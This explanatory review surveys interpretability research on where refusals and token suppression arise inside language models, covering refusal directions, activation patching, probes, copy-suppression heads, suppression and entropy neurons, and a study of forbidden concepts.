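# Where refusal and inhibition arise in language model computation

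## How a language model arrives at an answer or a refusal

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. Companies train these models to answer questions and follow instructions, and to refuse some requests. A model may refuse because the request counts as harmful or against the developer's policy (a safety refusal), or because it lacks the fact the user asked for (a knowledge refusal). Both kinds are often short stock replies, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

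Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, have tried to find the parts of a model that produce answers and refusals. To follow their results, readers need to know some facts about how the models work and what the usual experiments measure, which this section introduces with one made-up request. A user types "How do I break into a house?" and the model generates "I", the first word of "I can't help with that."

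### From the prompt to the first word

Software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then wraps them in a chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's begins. The last few tokens of the prompt therefore come from the template and are the same for every request. Much of the research focuses on this stretch, the decision position, because the reply starts directly after it.

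The template tokens affect whether the model refuses, even though they contain nothing about burglary. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often three models refused harmful instructions with and without the template tokens that normally follow the instruction. Without them, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. The models still refused most of the instructions, so refusal does not depend entirely on these tokens. Removing them also makes the prompt unfamiliar to the model, which may account for some of the drop.

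Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3 8B). The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) gives the update as

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

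where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ and layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what its feed-forward block, or MLP, adds. The final vector is then simply the original token vector plus the output of every layer, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This is what makes the experiments possible, because a researcher can single out one term of the sum and remove or replace it. The terms are not independent, however. Later layers compute their own contributions from the running total, so a change to an early term also changes many of the terms after it.

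An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It assigns a weight to each earlier position, takes a weighted mix of the information there and adds the result to the residual stream. In our example, a head at the last template token might put most of its weight on "break" and copy information about burglary. Some heads must copy information about the request this way, because attention is the only route between positions. Without it, the last position would hold no information about the request, only a template marker. Many heads could do this. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) screened 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards.

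MLP neurons, by contrast, process one position at a time. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector at that position and adds another vector, scaled by how strongly it responds. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues, so many neurons must share dimensions.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

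$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

### A refusal is generated text

The model uses this same procedure for refusals and answers. If the highest-scoring words are "I", then "can't", then "help", the user sees a refusal, produced with the same layers and vocabulary the model would use to explain the rules of chess. Refusing therefore doesn't require a separate mechanism. Some components inside the model may still specialise in it, but whether they do has to be tested empirically. A company can also use a second program, such as Meta's Llama Guard, to screen a model's inputs or outputs, but that is a different system.

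Because refusals have such regular openings, researchers can estimate the chance of one without generating any text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, listed for each model family the tokens that usually begin a refusal, and added up their probabilities at the end of the prompt:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t$$

The set $R$ contains only the token "I" for Google's Gemma models, and the first tokens of "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" for Qwen. The measure takes little compute and separates harmful from harmless prompts well in the Gemma model whose results are plotted. It is only a proxy, though, since a helpful answer can also start with "I".

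Checking the full reply for stock refusal phrases can also mislead. In one case that Arditi and colleagues report, an altered model said it could not help and then helped anyway. In another, a model asked to prove that the Earth is flat used no refusal phrase and explained why the Earth is round. Whether the second reply counts as a refusal depends on the definition, so studies that define refusal differently can disagree about the same behaviour.

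Because sampling is random, the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. This matters most for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four such models produce five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and five replies from each chain. For some prompts, the outcome depended almost entirely on which chain the model wrote. They argue that a model without a chain of thought has to choose between refusing and answering at the boundary between prompt and reply. Most research on refusal concerns that older kind of model.

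### Three meanings of inhibition

The word "inhibition" appears in this literature for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from running them together.

Inhibition can mean lowering the score, or logit, of a particular token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head that does this in GPT-2 Small, an early and very small OpenAI model with no training in refusal. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

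Inhibition can also mean that one component weakens the effect of another. Because the components' contributions are vectors that are added together, a component can do this by adding the negative of what an earlier one contributed. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in neurons whose output weights point roughly opposite to their input weights, and suggested that it might free up space in the residual stream. This kind of inhibition could make a refusal more or less likely. For example, a component that responds to signs of a locksmithing course might cancel a contribution that "break into" had triggered, leading the model to answer.

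The third meaning is the behaviour itself, declining a request. A refusal need not involve the other two kinds of inhibition, because softmax can make an answer less likely without its logit being lowered. Suppose the only possible first words are "To", which begins the answer and has a logit of 4, and "I", which begins the refusal and has a logit of 2. "To" then has a probability of 88%. If some component raises the logit of "I" from 2 to 7, the probability of "To" drops to about 5%, although its own logit is still 4. Lowering the logit of "To" from 4 to −1 instead gives exactly the same probabilities, so someone who sees only the output cannot tell whether the refusal was promoted or the answer was suppressed.

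Many internal measurements also cannot distinguish the three kinds of inhibition. For example, Frank scores components by their contribution to a refusal token relative to a matched answer token, and this difference grows whether the refusal logit rises or the answer logit falls. Establishing suppression requires showing that the answer's own logit fell, or that one component cancelled another's contribution. Evidence for one kind of inhibition is therefore not evidence for the others.

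### The experimental methods

Some studies compare two versions of one model. The base model has only been pretrained, which teaches it to continue text. Given the burglary question, it might continue with more questions, as the text of a web page would. The instruct model is the base model after further training to follow instructions and refuse, and it replies "I can't help with that."

With other methods, researchers study a single model while it runs. A probe is a simple classifier trained to identify some property from the model's activations, the numbers it computes during a run. For example, researchers might train a probe on the residual stream at the decision position to predict whether the model will refuse.

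In ablation, researchers remove the contribution of a component or direction and see what changes. If the model answers the burglary question once a certain head's output is set to zero, that head played some part in the refusal. Zero is an arbitrary value, so many researchers prefer to substitute the component's average output. They can also ablate a direction in the residual stream along which some property of the text or the coming response varies. To do this, they replace the residual stream vector $x$ with $x' = x - \hat r(\hat r \cdot x)$, where $\hat r$ is a unit vector in that direction. This leaves everything else in $x$ unchanged.

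Steering adds a vector to the residual stream: $x' = x + r$. Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. When they added it to a Gemma model's activations, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. They caution that the direction's meaning remains unclear and that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

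In activation patching, or interchange, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on another prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend using two prompts that differ in one key respect, such as "How do I break into a house?" and "How do I move into a house?" Because everything the prompts share, such as the language and the form of a question, stays constant, the method can't detect components that respond the same way to both prompts, even if the model could not refuse without them.

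The direction of the swap determines whether it tests necessity or sufficiency. If replacing an activation in the "break" run with one from the "move" prompt removes the refusal, the original activation was necessary for the refusal. If inserting an activation from the "break" prompt into the "move" run makes the model refuse to discuss moving house, that activation was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If a refusal requires both a signal of harm and a signal that the user wants instructions, each is necessary, but inserting only one does not trigger a refusal. If either of two heads can trigger a refusal alone, each is sufficient, but disabling only one does not prevent it.

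As with the two redundant heads, other components in some models partly take over when a researcher disables the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the replacement made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Tests of sufficiency can also mislead, because a late activation already contains the results of everything before it. Copying the entire final vector from one run to the other would reproduce the refusal perfectly without showing where it came from.

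In practice, necessity and sufficiency also come in degrees. The head that Frank identifies as the most likely trigger in Qwen3-8B scored 1.13% on necessity and 0.34% on sufficiency, measured as shares of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. Both scores are small but well above chance.

### Reading a signal and using it

Probes deserve more caution than the other methods because they do not intervene on anything. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers erased properties such as parts of speech from a model's representations. High probe accuracy for a property did not necessarily mean that erasing it greatly reduced the model's performance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses,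 which further tests must then confirm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also urges care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

Activations have so many dimensions that a probe can find a pattern in almost anything. Frank trained probes to pick out politically sensitive prompts, and they reached 100% accuracy, but so did probes trained on shuffled labels. The two differed only when tested on a category of prompts absent from the training data, where the real probes scored 91–100% and the others performed at chance. Even a sound probe may detect something other than harm, because harmful prompts in a typical dataset also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary, and a probe could use any of these differences to tell them apart.

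Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the difference between information a probe can read and information the model uses, though for truth rather than refusal. They took a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and split its signal into sparse autoencoder features, which are learned components that are easier to interpret than raw activations and of which only a few are active at a time. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output changed up to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the ordering held but the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the size of the effect is less certain than the 27% figure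 suggests.

### What there is to locate

The question of where a refusal arises includes three narrower ones: which components turn a representation of the request into a tendency to refuse, what those components read, and which components express the refusal by raising the logit of "I" at the end. The burglary question has a harmful aim, a suspicious verb and a general resemblance to prompts that the model refused in training, and any of these might be enough to trigger a refusal. The components that express the refusal need not be the ones that started the process. For example, the head that Frank identifies as a trigger in Qwen3-8B directly accounts for less than 1% of the measured effect on the output.

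The hardest question is whether these parts can operate separately, and there is some reason to think they can. Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful instructions that a model had wrongly accepted. At the last token of the instruction, the activations resembled those for harmful requests that the model refuses. A few tokens later, at the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that it accepts. If that pattern is general, a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it, which raises the question of what happens between those two positions.

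## Attention heads and neurons that lower the score of particular words

Language models routinely lower the scores of particular words, mostly for reasons unrelated to harm. Researchers have studied this suppression most closely in GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, older families of base models that were not trained to refuse. In these models, suppression is part of ordinary prediction. If refusal also involves suppression, some of the mechanisms behind it may form before safety training.

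### Lowering one word or raising another

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^c$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_t+c}}{\sum_u e^{z_u+c}} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Lowering one word's logit by 2 has the same effect as raising every other word's logit by 2, so suppression is always relative to the other words. Suppose a model is choosing the first word of a reply from three candidates: "Sure" with a logit of 3, "I" with 2 and "The" with 0. "I" would take the lead if the logit of "Sure" fell by more than 1 or its own logit rose by more than 1.

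| Logits (Sure, I, The) | Sure | I | The |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 3, 2, 0 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| "Sure" lowered by 2: 1, 2, 0 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| "I" raised by 2: 3, 4, 0 | 0.265 | 0.721 | 0.013 |

After either change, "I" is 2.7 times as likely as "Sure", so we can't tell the changes apart by comparing those two words, just as in the earlier two-word example. We can tell them apart by checking the third word, "The", which becomes more likely if the score of "Sure" fell and less likely if the score of "I" rose.

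Real vocabularies are much larger (GPT-2's has 50,257 tokens), so researchers often compare a word's logit with the average over the vocabulary. By this measure, a component suppresses a word if it lowers that word's logit by more than it lowers the average.

### A head that writes against the model's own prediction

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. McDougall and colleagues studied one head in the second-to-last layer, which they label L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), and named its main job copy suppression. Take the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", which continues with "passwords". The process has three steps:

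1. Earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, in this case "Adobe".
2. L10H7 reads this prediction from the residual stream at the current position and attends back to the earlier "Adobe".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "Adobe". "Passwords" becomes more likely as a result, even if its own logit stays where it was.

In the second step, the head responds to the word the model is about to produce and attends little to words that appear in the text but are unlikely to come next. It therefore does not suppress every repeated word.

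The researchers checked steps 2 and 3 in the head's weights, token by token. For the output side, they calculated how attending to a given token would change every logit. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. For the attention side, they gave the head a prediction of one token and calculated which token it would match most strongly. It was the same token in 95.7% of cases. They also tested whether the head was just matching repeats of the current word, which was possible because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the end. The match was much weaker when they fed in a representation of the current word instead of a prediction.

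To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they stripped away everything else. At each position they kept only the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output only the part that pointed against the token in question. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

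$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{stripped}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

The denominator is the average divergence after replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its mean. The result was 76.9% on ordinary web text and 88.1% on the 1% of cases where ablating the head did the most damage. This is an unusually complete account of one component, but it covers only the head's direct effect on the output and does not explain when the head becomes active or how strongly.

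L10H7's behavior also explains some puzzling earlier results. Researchers studying narrow tasks had found what they called negative heads, which consistently pushed against the right answer. In sentences where the model should complete a name, for instance, some heads lowered the score of the correct name. McDougall and colleagues argue that these heads were doing copy suppression, and that copying happened to be correct in those tasks. L10H7 also stands out on a quite different test, in which the model continues a repeated sequence of random tokens. When a head is tested on only one kind of prompt, a general function can easily look like a specialized one or a mistake.

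It is less certain how far this extends beyond GPT-2 Small. The attention test picked out two of the three most negative heads in GPT-2 Medium, and the Pythia models showed a weaker version of the behaviour, but nobody has worked out the mechanism in these models in the same detail.

Copy suppression also helps explain self-repair, in which other components make up for a disabled one. When a researcher disables the heads that copy a name to the output, L10H7 and a second negative head, L11H10, have less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower the name's score by less. The score therefore falls by less than the copying heads had been contributing. In the name-completion task, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads, known as backup heads, contributed by attending more to the name and raising its logit.

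### Heads that redirect another head's attention

Some heads also lower a word's score indirectly in the name-completion task. The model completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the sensible next word is "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification, because the missing name is the indirect object. Late in GPT-2 Small, mover heads attend to a name in the text and copy it to the output. Inhibition heads in earlier layers make the mover heads attend less to "John".

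Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, examined how this signal gets from one head to another. A head in layer 3 first detects repeated words. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 read its output and write a signal into the residual stream at the last position. A mover head in layer 9 then uses that signal to compute where to attend. They defined an inhibition score as the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". The score ranges from 1, when all of the head's attention goes to "Mary", to −1, when all of it goes to the first "John".

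The signal itself turned out to be very simple. Each head's output matrix is a sum of 64 pieces, and each piece can write only along a single line in the residual stream. Merullo and colleagues looked for pieces that line up with what the mover head reads, using a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed:

$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

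Here $W_1$ is what one head writes, $W_2$ is what the later head reads, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the overall size of a matrix. The score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads, but when it was applied to the pieces, one or two stood out in each inhibition head. In one head, the highest-scoring piece was five standard deviations above the average. Deleting one of these pieces generally cut the inhibition score by 7–14%, although one of the four heads had little effect on its own.

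They then took 200 sentences, half with the repeated name first and half with it second, and replaced an inhibition head's output with different points along its line. Moving in one direction made the mover head avoid the first name, and moving in the other made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. So the inhibition heads signal which position to avoid, rather than a particular word as L10H7 does ("not Adobe"). In another task, where the model had to recall an item from a list, adjusting the same mechanism often raised its accuracy by more than 20%.

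In the three-word example, the inhibition heads cause "Mary" to receive a boost that would otherwise have gone to "John". A method that measures only each head's direct contribution to the logits would miss these heads. Heads involved in refusal could in principle act either directly or indirectly, so such a method could miss some of them too.

Some neurons inhibit an entire attention head, regardless of which words it promotes. A head has to distribute all of its attention, and heads with nothing useful to do often put it on the marker at the start of the text. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found that for the median head in GPT-2 Medium, attending to this marker produces an output about 19 times smaller than attending to an average token. They also found neurons that increase a later head's attention to the marker. When they removed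 one such neuron's input to a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

### Neurons that push words down

A fairly easy way to work out which words an MLP neuron raises or lowers is to multiply its output weights by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into logits. This gives a number for every word in the vocabulary. When the neuron fires, it raises the logits of words with large positive numbers and lowers those of words with large negative numbers. The method is most reliable in the last layer, because later layers can change the effect of an earlier neuron.

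For a long time, researchers looked mainly at the words a neuron promotes. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) also looked at the words neurons suppress, using Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the first half of each model's layers, they found neurons that fire almost only for one word or a small group of related words. The largest model had 5,351 of these token-detecting neurons. One fires for "weather" and its variants. It raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token-detecting neurons lowered the scores of the words that triggered them.

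This resembles copy suppression, except that the "weather" neuron responds to the word the model has just read, while L10H7 responds to a word the model is about to write. Voita and colleagues conclude that the neurons' purpose is to remove the identity of the current word once the model has used it. The weights support the idea that something is removed, but the purpose is an inference, because the researchers did not disable the neurons to see whether later predictions got worse.

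Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons by how they change the scores of words in the vocabulary. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a small set of related words and leaves most others alone, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of such a set. In five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the layers, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern.

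Gurnee and colleagues found that these late suppression neurons fire far more often when the next word belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years, such as "1970", fires far more often when the next word is a year than when it isn't. Their explanation is that these neurons fire when such a word is plausible but not certain. Some neurons then raise the scores of years and others lower them, and the total gives a better estimate than any one neuron would.

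Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to 11 models, including Microsoft's Phi family. Prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through, and suppression neurons were densest in the last layers of every model. They also trained probes on the activations of individual neurons to predict whether the next word would end in "-ing". Suppression neurons were the best single predictors, but groups of neurons did better. Probe results are only suggestive, but these fit the idea that suppression neurons track plausible words.

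A suppression neuron's activity is therefore a poor sign that the model won't output a word. The neuron may well be firing because the word already has a high score, and the model may still output it.

### Neurons that change confidence and leave the ranking alone

A further group of neurons can make the leading word less likely without targeting it. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that had very large output weights and almost no effect on the logits. This was odd, because training penalises large weights, and a neuron in the last layer has nothing left to influence except the logits. They proposed that it works through layer normalisation, a step that rescales the final vector before the model computes the scores. The step subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. If a neuron makes the vector larger in a direction that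 the unembedding matrix ignores, $\sigma$ grows to $\sigma'$ and all the logits shrink by the same factor:

$$z' \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\, z$$

If this halves the logits in the three-word example, from 3, 2 and 0 to 1.5, 1 and 0, the probability of "Sure" drops from 0.705 to 0.547, while "I" rises to 0.331 and "The" to 0.122. The words stay in the same order, but the probability is spread more evenly among them. Researchers call these entropy neurons because entropy measures that evenness.

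The example also makes the earlier test more precise, since "The" became more likely here too, although nothing singled out "Sure". The two cases can be distinguished by the ratio between the other two words, because "I" remains 7.4 times as likely as "The" when only "Sure" loses score, but is only 2.7 times as likely after the halving.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) confirmed the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They replaced a neuron's activity with its average, once with the rescaling free to change and once with it frozen, and measured the effect on the model's loss, the penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability. Freezing the rescaling made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it substantially shrank the effect for six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction of its full size. Roughly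 a dozen of the 768 dimensions in that model's residual stream have almost no direct effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

They also described a second kind, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each word's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall word frequencies, which are a sensible guess when the model has little other information. Unlike uniform rescaling, it can change how the words rank.

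Gurnee and colleagues found that increasing their entropy neuron's activation sometimes made the model more confident, and they suspected that the mechanism was more complicated. Still, an answer's probability can fall because the model becomes less confident in general, without any part of the model acting against that answer in particular.

### What the suppression might be for

Negative heads may form to correct errors made earlier in the model. Many words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early parts of the model may learn to copy them too freely, and later parts may learn to correct for this. The "Adobe" example fits this explanation well. McDougall and colleagues list it among several possible explanations, without choosing one.

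Calibration may also explain why models learn to lower the scores of particular words. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. Raising a word's probability from 98% to 99% lowers the penalty by only 0.01 if the word is right. If it is wrong, the probability left for all other words has halved, and the penalty rises by about 0.69. A component that weakens strong predictions can therefore reduce the average penalty even if it often weakens correct ones. L10H7 raises the entropy of the model's predictions and reduces its overconfidence, whereas most heads in GPT-2 Small do the opposite, but McDougall and colleagues warn that this could be a side effect of suppressing copies. The evidence that entropy neurons help calibration is stronger. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons spread out the model's predictions when it continues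 a repeated passage, where it tends to be very confident. They also found that neurons which lower confidence reduce the penalty when the model is wrong and increase it when the model is right.

The two accounts differ most clearly over correct answers, because a component that corrects errors should not lower their scores. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied prompts such as "The capital of France is" in GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models. The probability of the right city fell in the final layer. Most attention heads there added common tokens such as "and" and "a", while the MLP moved the residual stream away from the answer and towards an average token. Counteracting both effects in GPT-2 Small raised the probability of the right city from 5.53% to 25.93%.

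The researchers call this a universal mechanism against overconfidence. The heads work partly by promoting other words, which dilutes the answer rather than strictly suppressing it. It is also unclear whether 25.93% is the better figure. "The capital of France is" can continue in many ways, and the researchers note that the model tends towards safe continuations such as "not". A low probability for "Paris" may be a fair estimate of how often it would come next in web text.

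A much smaller model provides a more direct test of the correction account. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a model with one layer, two attention heads and no MLP to sort lists of ten numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were about 4.7 apart on average, the heads divided the range of numbers between them. When the average gap was 2.2, one head learned to copy numbers to the output and the other to lower the scores of the numbers it attended to. The second head's effect on the output resembles that of L10H7. But the two heads run in parallel in the same layer, so the suppressing head has no access to what the copying head has just written and can't be reacting to its mistakes.

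Disabling the suppressing head left the model's accuracy unchanged but slightly raised its loss and entropy, so the head had been making the model more confident, the opposite of L10H7's effect. Under softmax, lowering a word's score can have either effect, depending on the word. In the three-word example, subtracting 2 from the score of the leading word "Sure" cuts its probability to 0.245, while subtracting 2 from the score of its rival "I" raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.909. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppressing heads adjust the effect of copying heads in whichever direction helps, making a model less confident if it is often wrong and more confident if it is nearly always right.

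The way the head developed also counts against correction as a general explanation. It began as a second copying head and handled a shrinking share of the numbers before it switched to suppression. The researchers think the task was too easy to need two full heads, so the training penalty on large weights shrank one of them until it could contribute only small adjustments. The experiment shows that a head can learn to suppress words without having any errors to correct. It cannot rule out correction in GPT-2, because this is a toy model and its suppressing head lacks the step in which L10H7 reads an existing prediction.

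The remaining account is that suppression clears away information the model no longer needs. The main evidence is Voita and colleagues' token detectors. Lad and colleagues suggest this as one possible role of late suppression neurons, alongside ruling out invalid words and adjusting confidence. Lad and colleagues also found that entropy sometimes rises in the last layers of Pythia models, which looks more like calibration than sharpening a prediction. The accounts are compatible, and different components may well do different jobs, which is easier to defend than a single purpose for everything that lowers a logit.

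### Gated and looped models

Most of this evidence comes from designs that newer models have since changed. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and many others use gated neurons, which read the residual stream in two ways and multiply the results. In the most common version a neuron's activation is

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

where Swish lets positive values through and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a gated neuron can either add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it.

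Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 such models. A neuron strengthens what it detects if $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output weights point the same way (enrichment), and weakens it if they point in opposite directions (depletion). All 12 models tended towards enrichment in the early and middle layers and towards depletion in the last layers. But in GPT-2, neurons whose output opposes their input are mostly in the early layers, as are the token detectors in OPT. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that these older findings may not carry over to gated neurons. They suspect that late depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word, but they analysed only the weights and left ablation experiments for future work.

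Their case studies also make it harder to label a neuron as a suppressor. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model, usually lowers the score of "again" when it fires strongly, often in places where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead". But after the word "once", where "again" would be a natural continuation, the same neuron slightly raises its score. A more basic problem is that output weights alone cannot separate prediction neurons from suppression neurons in these models. Reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output weights leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, but every word the output weights seemed to promote then looks like one they suppress.

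That caveat applies to some of the newest evidence, which concerns looped models. These models run the same block of layers several times before producing a word, which adds computation without adding parameters. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, counted prediction and suppression neurons in several of them. In most, these neurons are mainly in a few closing layers that run only once, after the loop. Ouro, which has no closing layers, has them inside the repeated block, so they operate on every pass. Its internal state becomes readable as a next-word prediction towards the end of a pass, and the first layers of the next pass make it less word-like again.

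The split between promotion and suppression is doubtful, at least for the looped model built from Llama, because its neurons are gated. The counts also don't show what the neurons do in a given run. Their location is still informative, because neurons with strong effects on small sets of words appear wherever a model turns its internal state into a choice of word. In Ouro, that happens several times before the user sees any output.

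## Holding back a word when told to

The components in the last section lower the scores of words without any instruction to do so. Users can also tell a model to avoid a word, for example by asking for a description of a kitchen that never mentions knives. This is less drastic than a refusal because the model still answers. Such requests let researchers test whether the forbidden content disappears from the model's internal computation or only from its text.

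The result depends on which token positions researchers examine. The instruction "Do not mention knives" puts the word "knives" into the prompt, so the residual stream at that position holds information about knives from the start. The positions where the model writes its reply may not hold any.

### The white bear study

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, as the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues described in 1987. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B and repeated part of the work in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and self-harm, and 136 tasks such as "Describe an arctic environment." They gave each task alone and with each of four added instructions: "Include white bear in the description",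 "Do not mention white bear", a ban on something unrelated such as flowers, and a ban that described the concept without naming it ("Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions").

For every concept and layer, they trained a probe that scores from 0 to 1 how clearly the activations indicate the concept. At the tokens associated with the concept, the average score in layer 4 was 0.883 under the direct ban, 0.873 when the prompt asked for the concept and 0.073 when the prompt left it out. In the last layer, the averages were 0.846, 0.870 and 0.258, so the model had not erased the concept at those positions. At the last token alone, the ban raised the score by 0.278 in layer 3, but the increase shrank in deeper layers.

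The concept also remained readable when the prompt never named it. Averaged over all tokens and layers, Llama's score was 0.553 under the indirect ban, compared with 0.138 with no instruction and 0.772 with a request to include the concept. The other two models' scores followed the same order. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may have to keep a forbidden concept represented so that it can check its output for it.

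### A simpler explanation

The concept may be active simply because the prompt mentions it. At layer 0, before any layer has processed the text, the probe at the concept's tokens already scored 0.802, whether the prompt forbade the concept or requested it. From layer 8 on, the score was 0.02 to 0.07 lower when the prompt forbade the concept, though it should have been higher if the ban itself made the concept more active. Ramnauth and Scassellati accept that this is not a full white bear effect, and that their experiments do not establish what the representations do during generation.

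The indirect ban doesn't name the concept, so repetition of the name can't be the whole explanation, but the ban still describes a polar bear. The study has no matching prompt that asks for a large white arctic mammal, so it can't isolate the effect of forbidding. In Mistral, the gap between the indirect ban and no instruction was widest at layer 0, before the model has combined the words of the prompt or could have begun to monitor anything, so words such as "arctic" and "mammal" seem to be enough to raise the probe's reading.

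The replies themselves give only weak evidence that forbidden concepts leak out. Their semantic similarity to the forbidden concept averaged 0.285 under the direct ban and 0.273 without an instruction. It was higher still, at 0.297, under the unrelated ban, which forbade flowers instead of white bears. Some of the difference between the two bans may come from replies that named the concept, which 12.3% did under the unrelated ban and none did under the direct ban. There may have been none under the direct ban only because the researchers excluded replies that broke it.

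*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports more direct signs that mentioning a concept is enough to activate it. The paper uses a method that estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. While Claude models copied unrelated text, a concept they had been told to ignore appeared in these estimates less often than one they had been told to think about, but more often than with no instruction, when it almost never appeared. A bare mention could prime a concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The activation that follows "ignore X" may therefore come from the mention of X rather than from any effort to avoid it.

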